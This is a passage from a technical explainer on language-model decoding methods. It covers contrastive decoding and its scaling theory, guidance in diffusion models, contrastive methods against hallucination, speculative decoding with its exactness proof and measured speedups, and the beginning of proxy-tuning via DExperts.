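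Chang and colleagues write the method slightly differently, dividing the small model's logits by a temperature T and subtracting the result from the large model's logits. Apart from an overall scale factor, this is the adjustable formula with β = 1/(T − 1), so T = 3 corresponds to β = 0.5 and T = 2 to β = 1. As T falls towards 1, β grows without limit, and so does the size of the hypothetical model. The theorem therefore requires T to be above 1.

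The 2022 experiments did not meet this condition. Li and colleagues set the small model's temperature to 1.0 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2. At 1.0, the score depends only on how fast each token's logit rises with model size, which corresponds to an infinitely large model. At 0.5, the small model's logits count double, and the same algebra oddly implies that the method would favor the tokens to which a model of about 7 million weights, far smaller than either GPT-2 model, assigns the lowest probability. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain why low temperatures helped with creative writing, so it doesn't cover the experiments that made the method known.

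### How well the theory fits the results

In the 2022 tests, text improved as the size gap between the models grew. The theory gives two reasons. At a given β, a larger gap implies a larger hypothetical model, and a trend observed over a wider range of sizes is a safer basis for extrapolation. A very small model is also less likely to get easy answers right, so subtracting its predictions does less damage to them. The theory is also consistent with the harm from strong contrast. At β = 1, LLaMA-65B and the 1.5-billion-weight model imply a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion weights, which is an extrapolation far beyond the only two sizes it is based on.

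It fits less well with O'Brien and Lewis's result from subtracting LLaMA-7B from LLaMA-65B. For any positive β, the hypothetical model has more than 65 billion weights, so the score should have been at least a little higher than LLaMA-65B's own. Instead, it was slightly lower.

The LLaMA family contains several sizes, so the results also allow a rough comparison with real larger models. According to the straight line, the 30-billion model at β = 0.25 should behave like one of about 63 billion. Contrast raised its GSM8K score by 4.8 points, less than a third of the gap between it and the real 65-billion model. The 7-billion model at β = 1 should behave like one of about 33 billion, but it gained only 0.3 points, while the real 30-billion model scored 24.5 points higher. The plausibility threshold and any differences in training between the models make this comparison inexact, but the shortfalls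 are large. The straight line seems to give the right direction over short distances but to overstate how far the large model moves.

*EpiCoDe* (2025) provides further evidence that a wider gap isn't always better. The method extends the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, then contrasts the result with the ordinary fine-tuned model of the same size. Using a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion weights as the weaker model beside one with 7 billion sometimes helped, but less than using a weaker model of equal size. In two runs on a mathematics test, subtracting an extended version of the 1.5-billion model cut accuracy from about 57% to about 16%. These pairs differ in training as well as size, so they don't test the theorem directly, but they do show that two models from one family can still be a bad match.

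The theory also gives a reason to choose both models from the same family. If the models differ only in size, the subtraction isolates the effect of size, but if their training texts differ too, it also reverses the small model's biases. In Chang and colleagues' example, subtracting a small model that mentions Biden far more often than Trump would push the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024. The argument is good, but the evidence is thin, because both earlier teams chose their main pairs from one family and did not compare them with pairs from different families.

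The best β varies by task. Chang and colleagues suggest that the linear trend breaks down sooner on some tasks, which need a smaller β. They did not measure the trend separately for each task, so this explanation could fit almost any pattern of results.

### When the obvious answer loses

The straight-line assumption predicts a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point clearly to bees. Both models identify this answer, but only the large one also gives some probability to "invertebrates", which is partly wrong because the question is about something that flies and many invertebrates can't.

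The probabilities below are invented to show how the rarer answer can win at β = 0.5.

| Answer | Small model, q | Large model, p | p/q | p × (p/q)^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| Invertebrates | 0.002 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.71 |

A larger model can raise the probability of "bees" only slightly because it is already high. "Invertebrates" starts near zero, partly because it is a rare word, so a modest gain in probability produces a huge gain in its logit. The formula extrapolates that gain as if it would continue at the same rate in a larger model. A real larger model would probably give both answers a little more probability and still rank "bees" higher.

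The plausibility threshold doesn't prevent this. It protects an answer that has nearly all the probability, as in the "unicorn" example, but here "invertebrates" has more than a tenth of the probability of "bees", so it remains a candidate. A stricter threshold would remove it, but would also remove many good alternatives in other texts.

Chang and colleagues saw the effect in Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. They gave the models the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden" and recorded the probability of each next word. Even the smallest model could predict these words, so contrastive decoding with T = 1 gave them probabilities close to zero at every position. With T = 2, the probabilities were still far from those of the real models.

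The same weakness may explain the small losses on factual recall and everyday knowledge, since a small model can answer many of those questions correctly. It may be harmless in creative writing, where an unexpected word can even help.

### A repair that uses the models in between

Chang and colleagues' remedy is asymptotic probability decoding, which estimates the probability each token would have in an infinitely large model of the same family. Unlike the linear method, it also uses medium-sized models and fits curves to probabilities instead of logits. Those curves have to level off because a probability can't exceed one.

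The work happens in advance, during a short training run on a million lines of Wikipedia:

1. All the models in the family read the text. At each position, the program records the probabilities they give to the large model's 20 most likely tokens and to some random others.
2. Subtracting the small model's logits from the large model's gives a first estimate of each token's probability at infinite size.
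3. A small extra network tries to draw an exponential curve that passes near the recorded probabilities and levels off at the estimate.
4. If no such curve fits well, the estimate is probably wrong, and training adjusts the small model so that the subtraction gives a better one. A penalty keeps its logits close to their original values.

During generation, the program uses the adjusted small model in place of the original. It no longer needs the medium-sized models, so generation takes the same amount of computation as ordinary contrastive decoding.

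One set of tests measured perplexity on questions. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answer. In one of these tests, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Large model | Test | Alone | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic probability decoding | Next larger real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | LAMBADA | 2.264 | 2.237 | 2.132 | 2.188 |
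| Pythia 6.9B | CommonsenseQA | 8.380 | 6.176 | 5.882 | 8.140 |
| OPT 6.7B | LAMBADA | 2.388 | 2.412 | 2.396 | 2.295 |
| OPT 6.7B | CommonsenseQA | 9.117 | 7.227 | 7.335 | 9.308 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | LAMBADA | 2.430 | 2.474 | 2.445 | 2.186 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | CommonsenseQA | 5.797 | 5.890 | 5.535 | 5.899 |

On Pythia, the new method clearly improved on contrastive decoding, and on both tests it did better than the real 12-billion-parameter model. Results on the science questions of QASC also support the diagnosis behind the method, that contrastive decoding does most harm to easy answers. The two methods performed about equally when the prompt contained only the question. When Chang and colleagues added the relevant facts, which made the answers easier, the new method had a lower perplexity than contrastive decoding (5.02 versus 5.69).

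The results for the other two families are mixed. On OPT, contrastive decoding did better than the new method on CommonsenseQA. Contrast brought a large improvement on that test even though the real 13-billion-parameter OPT model did worse than the 6.7-billion one, so it can't have been reproducing the real effect of size. On Qwen1.5, ordinary contrast raised perplexity on all five everyday-knowledge and science tests, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the larger model being only eight times the size of the smaller one.

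Some of these gains may also be overstated. For each test, Chang and colleagues report the best of several temperatures for both contrastive methods, but they didn't adjust the temperature of the large models' own distributions. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its ranking of the answers. Accuracy is less sensitive to confidence, and Pythia's accuracy on CommonsenseQA improved less, from 65.8% alone to 67.1% with contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the new method.

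A test of open-ended writing measured the share of names in a continuation, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. With OPT, in one typical setting, the share fell from 38.2% under contrastive decoding to 34.1% under the new method. With Pythia, it fell only from 42.2% to 41.1%. The variety of word pairs stayed similar, but severely repetitive continuations became more common in both families, rising from 0.8% to 3.4% for OPT. In a small human study, crowdworkers rated the new method as more factual but contrastive decoding as more informative. The rating for informativeness agrees with the comparison of contrastive decoding to a speaker who leaves out what the listener can guess.

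### The same subtraction in image generation

Image generators use the same kind of extrapolation, and there researchers have tested the idea of shared failures more directly. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears, following a class label or a text prompt. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans trained one network to predict each step both with the label and without it. At each step the program then moves the image away from the prediction without the label:

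guided prediction = w × (prediction with label) + (1 − w) × (prediction without label)

With w = 1 + β, the formula for classifier-free guidance is the same as the adjustable formula for contrastive decoding. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted classifier-free guidance.

Guidance makes images match the prompt more closely, but it also makes them look better, for reasons that were unclear. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a difference in accuracy between the model's predictions with and without a label. Training heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to any real image, so a model of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and gives some to strange or broken images. Without a label, the probability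 spreads even more widely, because the prediction is harder and usually gets only a small part of the training. The ratio of the probability with a label to the probability without one is highest near realistic images, so raising it moves the result towards them.

If this is right, the weaker prediction can use the label too. Karras and colleagues kept the label and used a smaller, less trained version of the same model as the guide. They measured quality by FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, they reached 1.01 for small images and 1.25 for larger ones, both records in 2024. Unlike ordinary guidance, the method improved quality without reducing variety.

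They also damaged a model deliberately to test whether guidance could undo the damage. The original model had an FID of 2.56. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal signals worsened the FID to 4.98, and switching off 10% in another copy worsened it to 15.00. Guiding the mildly damaged model with the badly damaged one brought the FID back to 2.55. The guiding model was much worse than the one it guided, but it cancelled the damage almost completely because both had the same kind of flaw.

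Karras and colleagues therefore conclude that the two models need compatible weaknesses. The gap in quality must also be large enough to outweigh accidental differences, such as the random starting values of their weights. Several findings on text agree with this. A trigram model made the wrong kinds of mistakes, a fully trained LLaMA-7B was too close to the large model, and a copy from early in its training worked well. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) applies the same principle without a second model. It produces the weaker prediction by switching off random parts of the main model while it runs.

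The images also show how contrast differs from lowering the temperature. In a simple two-dimensional test, the equivalent of a lower temperature pulled all samples towards the centre and left the outer parts of the true distribution empty. Guidance with a weaker model removed the unrealistic samples but kept the outer parts. This has not yet been tested on text, but language models also learn by covering their training data, so the argument may well apply to them.

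### Criticism from vision-language models

The strongest recent criticism concerns models that describe images. These models sometimes hallucinate, mentioning objects that are not in the picture. Several methods try to prevent this by running one model on both the normal input and a degraded version, then subtracting the second set of logits from the first. These methods contrast two inputs to one model rather than a large model with a small one, so their failures are only indirect evidence about the original method.

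*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three contrastive methods meant to reduce hallucinations. In visual contrastive decoding, the second run receives a noisy copy of the image. In instruction contrastive decoding, it receives the intact image with a misleading prompt, and in self-introspective decoding, it receives only the least informative parts of the image. The researchers asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, 9,000 questions about whether an object was present in an image. A method that corrects hallucinations should lower the score of "yes" when the object is absent, but visual contrastive decoding raised it for 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers. Adding the same constant to every question's score gave an accuracy of 86.9%, better than any of the three methods.

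Bendre and colleagues measured the share of image captions that mentioned an object absent from the image. With LLaVA, the share was 57.4% for ordinary sampling and 57.2% for visual contrastive decoding. It was 53.4% with the plausibility threshold alone, 51.4% when random noise of similar size replaced the contrast, and 50.0% with greedy choice. They conclude that the improvements reported for captions came from the threshold, which makes sampling more like greedy choice.

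That objection doesn't explain the gains on word problems, because O'Brien and Lewis compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding. But it does show that when the comparison is only with sampling, an effect of the threshold can be mistaken for an effect of the contrast.

The conclusion about vision-language models may also be too general. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, removed the threshold and measured the contrast alone on 2,000 images, each with five possible objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding favoured the true object in 41.6% of cases and reduced accuracy from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which degrades the model's internal representation of the image, favoured the true object in 98.3% of cases and raised accuracy to 83.1%. Tripling the contrast strength lowered accuracy to 63.3% with visual contrastive decoding and raised it to 87.2% with AvisC. The contrast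 can therefore carry information about the image if the degraded run loses the right information.

Contrast moves a correct token up relative to a wrong one only if the correct token's logit rises more from the weaker prediction to the stronger one than the wrong token's does. This holds whether the two predictions come from one model or two. In the example with bees, the wrong answer's logit rises more, so more contrast makes the result worse.

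Results for audio suggest which errors meet this condition. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the weaker prediction again came from the same model, for example with the sound removed. The two best methods corrected 41% of the cases in which Qwen2.5-Omni wrongly claimed to have received no audio, and 34% of those in which it guessed or refused to answer. They corrected only 23% of answers with faulty reasoning and 19% of confident assertions. Two other models made mostly errors of these last two kinds, and they gained little accuracy or lost some. Because the second run requires extra computation at every token, Lin and colleagues recommend using a small sample to check which errors a model makes before applying contrast.

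## How can a small model speed up a large one without changing its output?

Speculative decoding uses the small model only to predict the large model's next tokens, whereas contrastive decoding uses it to change what the large model writes. The large model then checks several predicted tokens in one pass, which often takes little longer than producing a single token.

Teams at Google Research and DeepMind developed the method independently. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) published it first, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen and colleagues followed about three months later. Both teams started from the observation that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Program code, for instance, contains many standard phrases that a small model can complete as well as a large one.

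### One round of drafting and checking

The program repeats the following round until the text is finished:

1. The small model writes γ tokens one after another, and the program keeps the distribution q from which it drew each of them.
2. The large model processes all γ tokens in one pass. This gives its own distribution p at each drafted position, and one more for the position after the last.
3. The program goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). A token always passes if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the small model does. If the small model gives it twice as much, it passes half the time.
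4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything drafted after it. It draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is the positive part of p minus q, rescaled to sum to one:

   r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σᵧ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

5. If every drafted token passes, the program draws a bonus token from the extra distribution computed in step 2.

A round therefore adds between 1 and γ + 1 tokens for a single pass of the large model, so the large model never needs more passes than it would alone, even if the small model's guesses are useless. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a model with 97 million weights, helped by a drafter with 6 million, wrote a 38-token sentence in nine passes.

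Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling don't change the method. The program applies them to both models' probabilities first and uses the adjusted values as p and q. With greedy decoding, each model's top token has all the probability, so the program accepts a drafted token exactly when it is the large model's first choice.

### Why the output still follows the large model

In the four-token example from the first section, only A can be rejected and replaced, because it is the only token to which the small model gives a higher probability than the large model does.

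| Token | p | q | Chance of passing if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Residual r | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The small model drafts A three quarters of the time, and the program keeps it in two thirds of those cases, which gives A a probability of 0.50. The program rejects 25% of all drafts. B replaces a rejected draft 64% of the time, which adds 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16 to the 0.14 from accepted drafts of B. B's total probability is therefore 0.30, exactly its probability under the large model, and the same holds for the others.

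The general proof follows the same two routes. A token x can appear because the small model drafted it and it passed, or because the program rejected some draft and then drew x as the replacement. The first route has probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

The chance that the program rejects a draft is one minus the sum of this quantity over all tokens:

1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ [p − min(p, q)] = Σ max(0, p − q)

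This is also the denominator of r, so it cancels when the two are multiplied, and the second route has probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the routes gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

If p(x) is smaller than q(x), the first term is p(x) and the second is zero. Otherwise the terms are q(x) and p(x) − q(x), which also add up to p(x). A bonus token comes directly from p. The next token therefore follows the large model's distribution given any text so far, and so does the text as a whole. This holds no matter how good the small model is.

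It does depend on the residual distribution. If the program drew the replacement from p itself, A in the example would come out at 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.625, and B at only 0.215. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) reports that this shortcut is widely used even though it is only approximate.

An older technique, rejection sampling, is also exact but rejects more drafts. It divides every p(x)/q(x) by the largest of these ratios and uses the result as the acceptance probability, which therefore never exceeds one. The largest ratio in the example is 4, for D, so the program would accept only a quarter of drafts instead of three quarters. Leviathan and colleagues show that their rule never accepts fewer drafts than rejection sampling.

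#### What exactness rules out

The guarantee means that the small model adds speed but not quality. Suppose B is the right answer, and the small model gives it a probability of 0.90 while the large model gives it 0.30. The small model would draft B nine times in ten, but the program would reject two thirds of those drafts, so B would still appear 30% of the time. The check removes the small model's better predictions along with its mistakes, so a bad drafter slows generation but can't make the text worse.

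Any improvement in quality has to be indirect. For example, a user could use the saved time to sample more solutions for majority voting, but the improvement would come from the large model's extra attempts. Some systems loosen the acceptance rule to keep more drafts, so they no longer guarantee unchanged output.

#### Exact up to rounding

Speculative and ordinary decoding sample from the same distribution, but the same seed usually produces different texts because the two methods use random numbers in different orders. Under greedy decoding, the texts should match word for word, but rounding can make them differ, and Chen and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics".

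Chordiya measured this effect on a laptop. With a compressed model, processing the last five tokens of a text together instead of one at a time shifted the logits by up to about 0.1. That was enough to change the top token when two candidates were nearly tied, even without drafting. On software without this problem, both methods produced identical greedy text for all five prompts.

Chordiya also compared about 9,200 sampled tokens from speculative decoding with as many from the large model alone. A chi-squared test detected no difference in token frequencies (p = 0.976). This sample is too small to rule out small deviations. But the proof already covers the rule, so the test mainly shows that the program implements it correctly.

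### The acceptance rate and the speedup

At a single position, the chance that a drafted token passes is the total of the "drafted and accepted" column, or

Σ min(p(x), q(x))

This measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q (Sharma, 2026, *When Is a Draft Accepted?*). In the example, the differences are 0.25, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, so the distance is 0.25 and the overlap is 0.75. The acceptance rate a is the average overlap over many positions.

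To estimate the time saved, Leviathan and colleagues assume that every drafted token passes with the same probability a, independently of the others. The first i tokens then all pass with probability aⁱ. A round always produces one token from the large model, plus one for each accepted draft, so the expected number is

1 + a + a² + … + a^γ = (1 − a^(γ+1)) / (1 − a)

Let c be the time of one small-model step relative to one large-model pass. A round consists of γ small steps and one large pass, so it takes γc + 1 times as long as generating one token in the ordinary way. Dividing the number of tokens by this time gives the speedup:

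speedup = (1 − a^(γ+1)) / ((1 − a)(γc + 1))

With a = 0.75, γ = 4 and c = 0.05, a round yields 3.05 tokens in 1.2 units of time, which makes generation about 2.5 times as fast. Drafting six or seven tokens raises the speedup to nearly 2.7. Drafting more than that lowers it, because each extra token takes another small-model step but is kept only if it and all the earlier ones pass. Even if drafting took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 4 here. Drafting a single token gives a speedup of (1 + a)/(1 + c), so some gain is possible whenever a is greater than c.

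#### How good the independence assumption is

Real text has easy and hard stretches, so the acceptance of one token can't be fully independent of the next. Chordiya's measurements at first seem to be strong evidence against the formula. With a drafter of 0.5 billion weights and a large model of 3 billion, the program kept 66.4% of the first tokens drafted in each round but only 24.2% of the fourth. Chordiya concludes that no constant acceptance rate can reproduce the number of tokens per round.

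But these percentages count every token after a rejection as rejected too. The program kept 34.8% of third tokens, so about 70% of the fourth tokens that followed three accepted ones were accepted. The corresponding rate is about 72% for both the second and third tokens. With a constant rate of 0.7, the formula predicts 2.8 tokens per round, close to the 2.7 that Chordiya measured.

It is less reliable for predicting a particular request. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of drafter in vLLM, a program many companies use to serve models. The number of accepted tokens varied markedly between requests, between datasets and within a single output. A program that drafted more tokens in easy stretches and fewer in hard ones would therefore waste fewer guesses. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that always knowing the best draft length in advance could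 raise the speedup by up to about 60% over a fixed length.

#### The extra arithmetic

The method saves time by doing more calculation, not less. In the example, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.05 tokens, and the small model's work comes on top. If ĉ is the small model's arithmetic per token relative to the large model's, the total grows by a factor of

(1 − a)(γĉ + γ + 1) / (1 − a^(γ+1))

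With ĉ = 0.05, this is about 1.7. The chip reads the large model's weights from memory once per round instead of once per token, which cuts this memory traffic to about a third. The tradeoff is worthwhile only while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity.

### The first results

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, using smaller models from the same family as drafters. They summarised the gain as two to three times, compared with Google's standard software for the model. These were the results for translation from English to German, one request at a time:

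| Drafter | Weights | c | a, greedy | Speedup, greedy | a, sampling | Speedup, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77 million | 0.02 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| T5-base | 250 million | 0.04 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| T5-large | 800 million | 0.11 | 0.82 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

The smallest drafter had the lowest acceptance rate but gave the largest speedup. Making the drafter ten times larger raised the greedy acceptance rate by only 0.07 but made each of its steps take more than five times as long. The formula predicts the same ordering but a smaller gap. Under greedy choice, it gives a speedup of 3.2 for T5-small, close to the measured 3.4, but 2.5 for T5-large, well above the measured 1.7. Leviathan and colleagues attribute the larger differences between predicted and measured speedups to software details and the independence assumption.

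In all these tests, acceptance was higher under greedy choice than under sampling. The four-token example shows one reason. Both models rank A first, so a greedy draft always passes, but a sampled draft passes only three times in four.

Even a drafter with no neural network helped a little. A bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it, had an acceptance rate of about 0.2 on the translation task. Because the model is just a table, c is practically zero, and with three drafted tokens the formula gives a speedup of 1.25. For LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion weights, a drafter with 100 million weights had an acceptance rate of 0.57 under sampling, and one with 8 billion reached 0.74.

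Chen and colleagues used the 4-billion-weight drafter they had trained for Chinchilla, with four drafted tokens per round:

| Task | Score alone | Score with drafting | Time per token alone | Time per token with drafting | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (XSum), sampling | 0.112 | 0.114 | 14.1 ms | 7.52 ms | 1.92 |
| Summaries (XSum), greedy | 0.157 | 0.156 | 14.1 ms | 7.00 ms | 2.01 |
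| Programming (HumanEval), sampling | 45.1% | 47.0% | 14.1 ms | 5.73 ms | 2.46 |

The scores stayed level, as expected from the proof. The 1.9-point rise on HumanEval is not evidence of an improvement, since the proof rules one out and sampled programs vary from run to run. On HumanEval and the greedy summaries, the model took less time per token, on average, than its chips would need to read the weights once.

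The drafter needed 1.8 milliseconds per step, which makes c about 0.13. Under the formula, the speedups with sampling imply acceptance rates of roughly 0.72 for summaries and 0.85 for code. For sampled summaries, drafting three tokens per round worked best, and longer drafts also made the total time for a text less predictable.

### Drafters that read the large model's internal states

Developers still use separate small models, and recent theory supports the early preference for very small ones. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) combines the speedup formula with known relations between a model's size, training data and accuracy. It concludes that the best drafter is about 200 times smaller than the large model, or about 350 million weights for a model with 70 billion weights.

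Much of the progress, however, has come from drafters that are not independent models. Each layer of a large model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and passes it to the next layer. These states already contain much of what the model is about to write. Chen and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that a drafter could take these states as input, but considered this less practical at large scale than training an ordinary small model.

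The EAGLE series of drafters does exactly this. The first version, from 2024, predicts the large model's next final-layer state and lets the large model's own output layer turn it into a token. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE-3*, found that more training data hardly improved that design, because the drafter had to imitate the states as well as guess the tokens. They changed three things:

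- The drafter learns to predict tokens directly and no longer has to reproduce the large model's states.
- It receives a mixture of states from low, middle and high layers, since the final layer is specialised for the very next token and says less about later ones.
- It practises on its own output during training. After the first guess, the large model has not yet processed the new token, so there is no state to read and the drafter must use its own output instead. A drafter without this practice gets worse with each further guess.

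EAGLE-3's drafter has only one layer. In tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, its acceptance rate stayed almost constant along the draft, while the original EAGLE's fell sharply. EAGLE-3 also proposes a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single chain, and the large model checks all the branches in one pass.

With greedy decoding, EAGLE-3 made Vicuna-13B generate text 5.5 times as fast on average over five tasks, and 6.5 times as fast on programming. A separate drafter with 68 million weights made it 1.9 times as fast. For Llama 3.3 70B, EAGLE-3's average speedup was 4.1 times. These speedups are large partly because the baseline was a general-purpose research library, which is slow. When the developers of SGLang, a program built for serving models at scale, tested Llama 3.1 8B with one request at a time, EAGLE-3 raised the speed from 158 to 373 tokens a second. That is a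 speedup of 2.4 times, compared with 4.4 times in the research library for the same model and conversation test.

Another option is multi-token prediction, in which developers train the large model from the start to predict several tokens ahead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 0.60 for the built-in predictor of one Qwen3 model and 0.28 for an EAGLE-3 drafter paired with another. Because the large models differed, this is only weak evidence about which design is better. The paper also reports that EAGLE-3's acceptance rate fell to nearly zero after a software update, even though the weights hadn't changed, so software can also cause a low rate.

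Valluri and colleagues use the large model as its own drafter. While a reasoning model is still working through its chain of thought, it also drafts an answer in a parallel request, using the reasoning finished so far. Once the reasoning is complete, the model checks the draft and keeps everything before the first part that fails. This reduced total waiting time by up to 24.1% on recent open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4.

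In these designs, the drafter is less and less a separate weak model that helps a strong one. An EAGLE drafter has little ability of its own and mostly decodes what the large model has already computed. It is meant to imitate the large model, so any differences in its predictions would only lower its acceptance rate.

### What makes a draft likely to pass

The overlap formula describes sampling, but many systems decode greedily, where only the top token matters. Sharma works out how close the small model must be to the large one to guarantee that a greedy draft passes. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) weighted by each token's probability under p. Drafters are often trained to minimize this divergence.

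In the four-token example, the large model's first choice is A at 0.50 and its second is B at 0.30. The smallest change that could make a drafter prefer B is to move both to 0.40 and leave C and D alone. The divergence would then be

0.50 × log(0.50/0.40) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.40) ≈ 0.025

Any drafter with a smaller divergence must rank A first, so its draft is certain to pass. The small model in the example has a divergence of about 0.157, which is too large for the guarantee, but it still ranks A first and its draft passes. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is mainly useful for showing when a tiny error in the drafter can cause a rejection, which happens when the large model's top two tokens are nearly tied. The guarantee allows a much larger divergence when the large model puts most of its probability on one token, but never more than log 2, about 0.69.

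A drafter's training data also affects how many of its tokens the large model accepts. *TAPS* (Zbib, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two one-layer EAGLE-2 drafters for Llama 3 8B, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversations. With greedy decoding on GSM8K, a mathematics test, the large model accepted an average of 5.04 tokens per check from the mathematical drafter and 3.72 from the conversational one. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, it accepted 2.54 from the mathematical drafter and 3.57 from the conversational one.

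Averaging the weights of the two drafters gave worse results than either drafter alone. Letting both propose continuations and having the large model check them together gave the best results, at 5.32 and 3.93. But Zbib and colleagues don't claim that this saves time, since the large model has to check a larger tree.

### Gains and losses on real hardware

The speedup formula assumes that checking γ + 1 tokens takes the large model no longer than producing one. If it takes v times as long, the 1 in the denominator becomes v:

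speedup = (1 − a^(γ+1)) / ((1 − a)(γc + v))

With the earlier values of a, γ and c, the gain disappears when v reaches about 2.85. A user therefore can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether speculative decoding will help.

In Chordiya's laptop tests, two of five combinations of models and software became faster and three became slower. The fastest gain came from the 3-billion-weight model with the half-billion-weight drafter, which ran at 1.61 times its normal speed with six drafted tokens. Drafting two to five tokens gave similar results. The three slower combinations ran at 0.33 to 0.52 times their normal speed with four drafted tokens.

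In one of the failures, the drafter took 18.0 milliseconds per step while the large model needed only 13.6, because the drafter ran on slower software despite having a third of the weights. In all three failures, the large model ran on llama.cpp, which is slow at checking short groups of tokens. For the 7-billion-weight model, the slow check more than cancelled the benefit of a fast drafter with reasonable guesses. Each round took about 199 milliseconds, made up of four drafting steps of 8.5 milliseconds each and a check of 164.9. A round yielded 2.6 tokens on average, or one every 76 milliseconds, compared with one every 43 for ordinary decoding. The measured time was slightly worse, at 84 milliseconds per token.

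On servers, the spare arithmetic runs out as the number of simultaneous requests, known as the batch size, grows. The SGLang team measured total output for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 chip, relative to ordinary decoding:

| Batch size | EAGLE | EAGLE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| 24 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.38 |

The older drafter stopped helping at a batch size of about 24. The newer one, which had more tokens accepted per check, still increased output by 38% at a batch size of 64. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports smaller gains from EAGLE-3, from 13% to 30%, for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights running in vLLM at batch sizes from 4 to 64.

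*AgentSpec* (2026) reports less favourable results for coding agents, also in vLLM. EAGLE-3 made them more than 2.5 times as fast with one request at a time, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. The studies used different models and workloads, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that there is no single batch size at which speculative decoding stops saving time.

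An operator also can't simply choose a favourable batch size. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that on a real server the batch size depends on how many requests arrive, whereas most published tests use one request at a time. In *Nightjar* (2025), drafting three tokens raised throughput by 15.5% at 15 requests a second. At 25 requests a second, drafting two tokens worked better than three, and under heavier load ordinary decoding was fastest. A server therefore does better to shorten its drafts as it gets busier, or to stop drafting altogether.

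Checking drafted tokens takes more work in mixture-of-experts models, so *Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) has the large model check only some of them. This raised EAGLE-3's throughput by 34.7% at a batch size of 64 on question answering, where the large model accepts relatively few drafted tokens. Because the speedup depends so much on the model, the software and the load, *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises operators to turn on speculative decoding only if a direct comparison on their own system shows a gain larger than the measurement uncertainty.

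## How can a small tuned model pass its training to a large untuned one?

Proxy-tuning tries to give a large model an ability that it lacks, which speculative decoding can't do because it leaves the large model's output unchanged. After pre-training, a language model can continue a text but often fails to follow requests, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on example conversations, human ratings or a particular task. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights takes a lot of hardware, and outsiders can't do it if the weights are private. With proxy-tuning, developers fine-tune a small model instead and add the resulting change in its logits to the large model's logits.

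### Steering with two opposed models

The formula comes from DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, designed mainly to keep models from writing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on inoffensive public comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). For each token, the program computes

new logit = base model's logit + β × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

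As in contrastive decoding, β is the weight on the difference between two models' logits. Before adding the difference, the program discards every token outside the base model's nucleus, so the added models can't restore a token that the base model gives a low probability.

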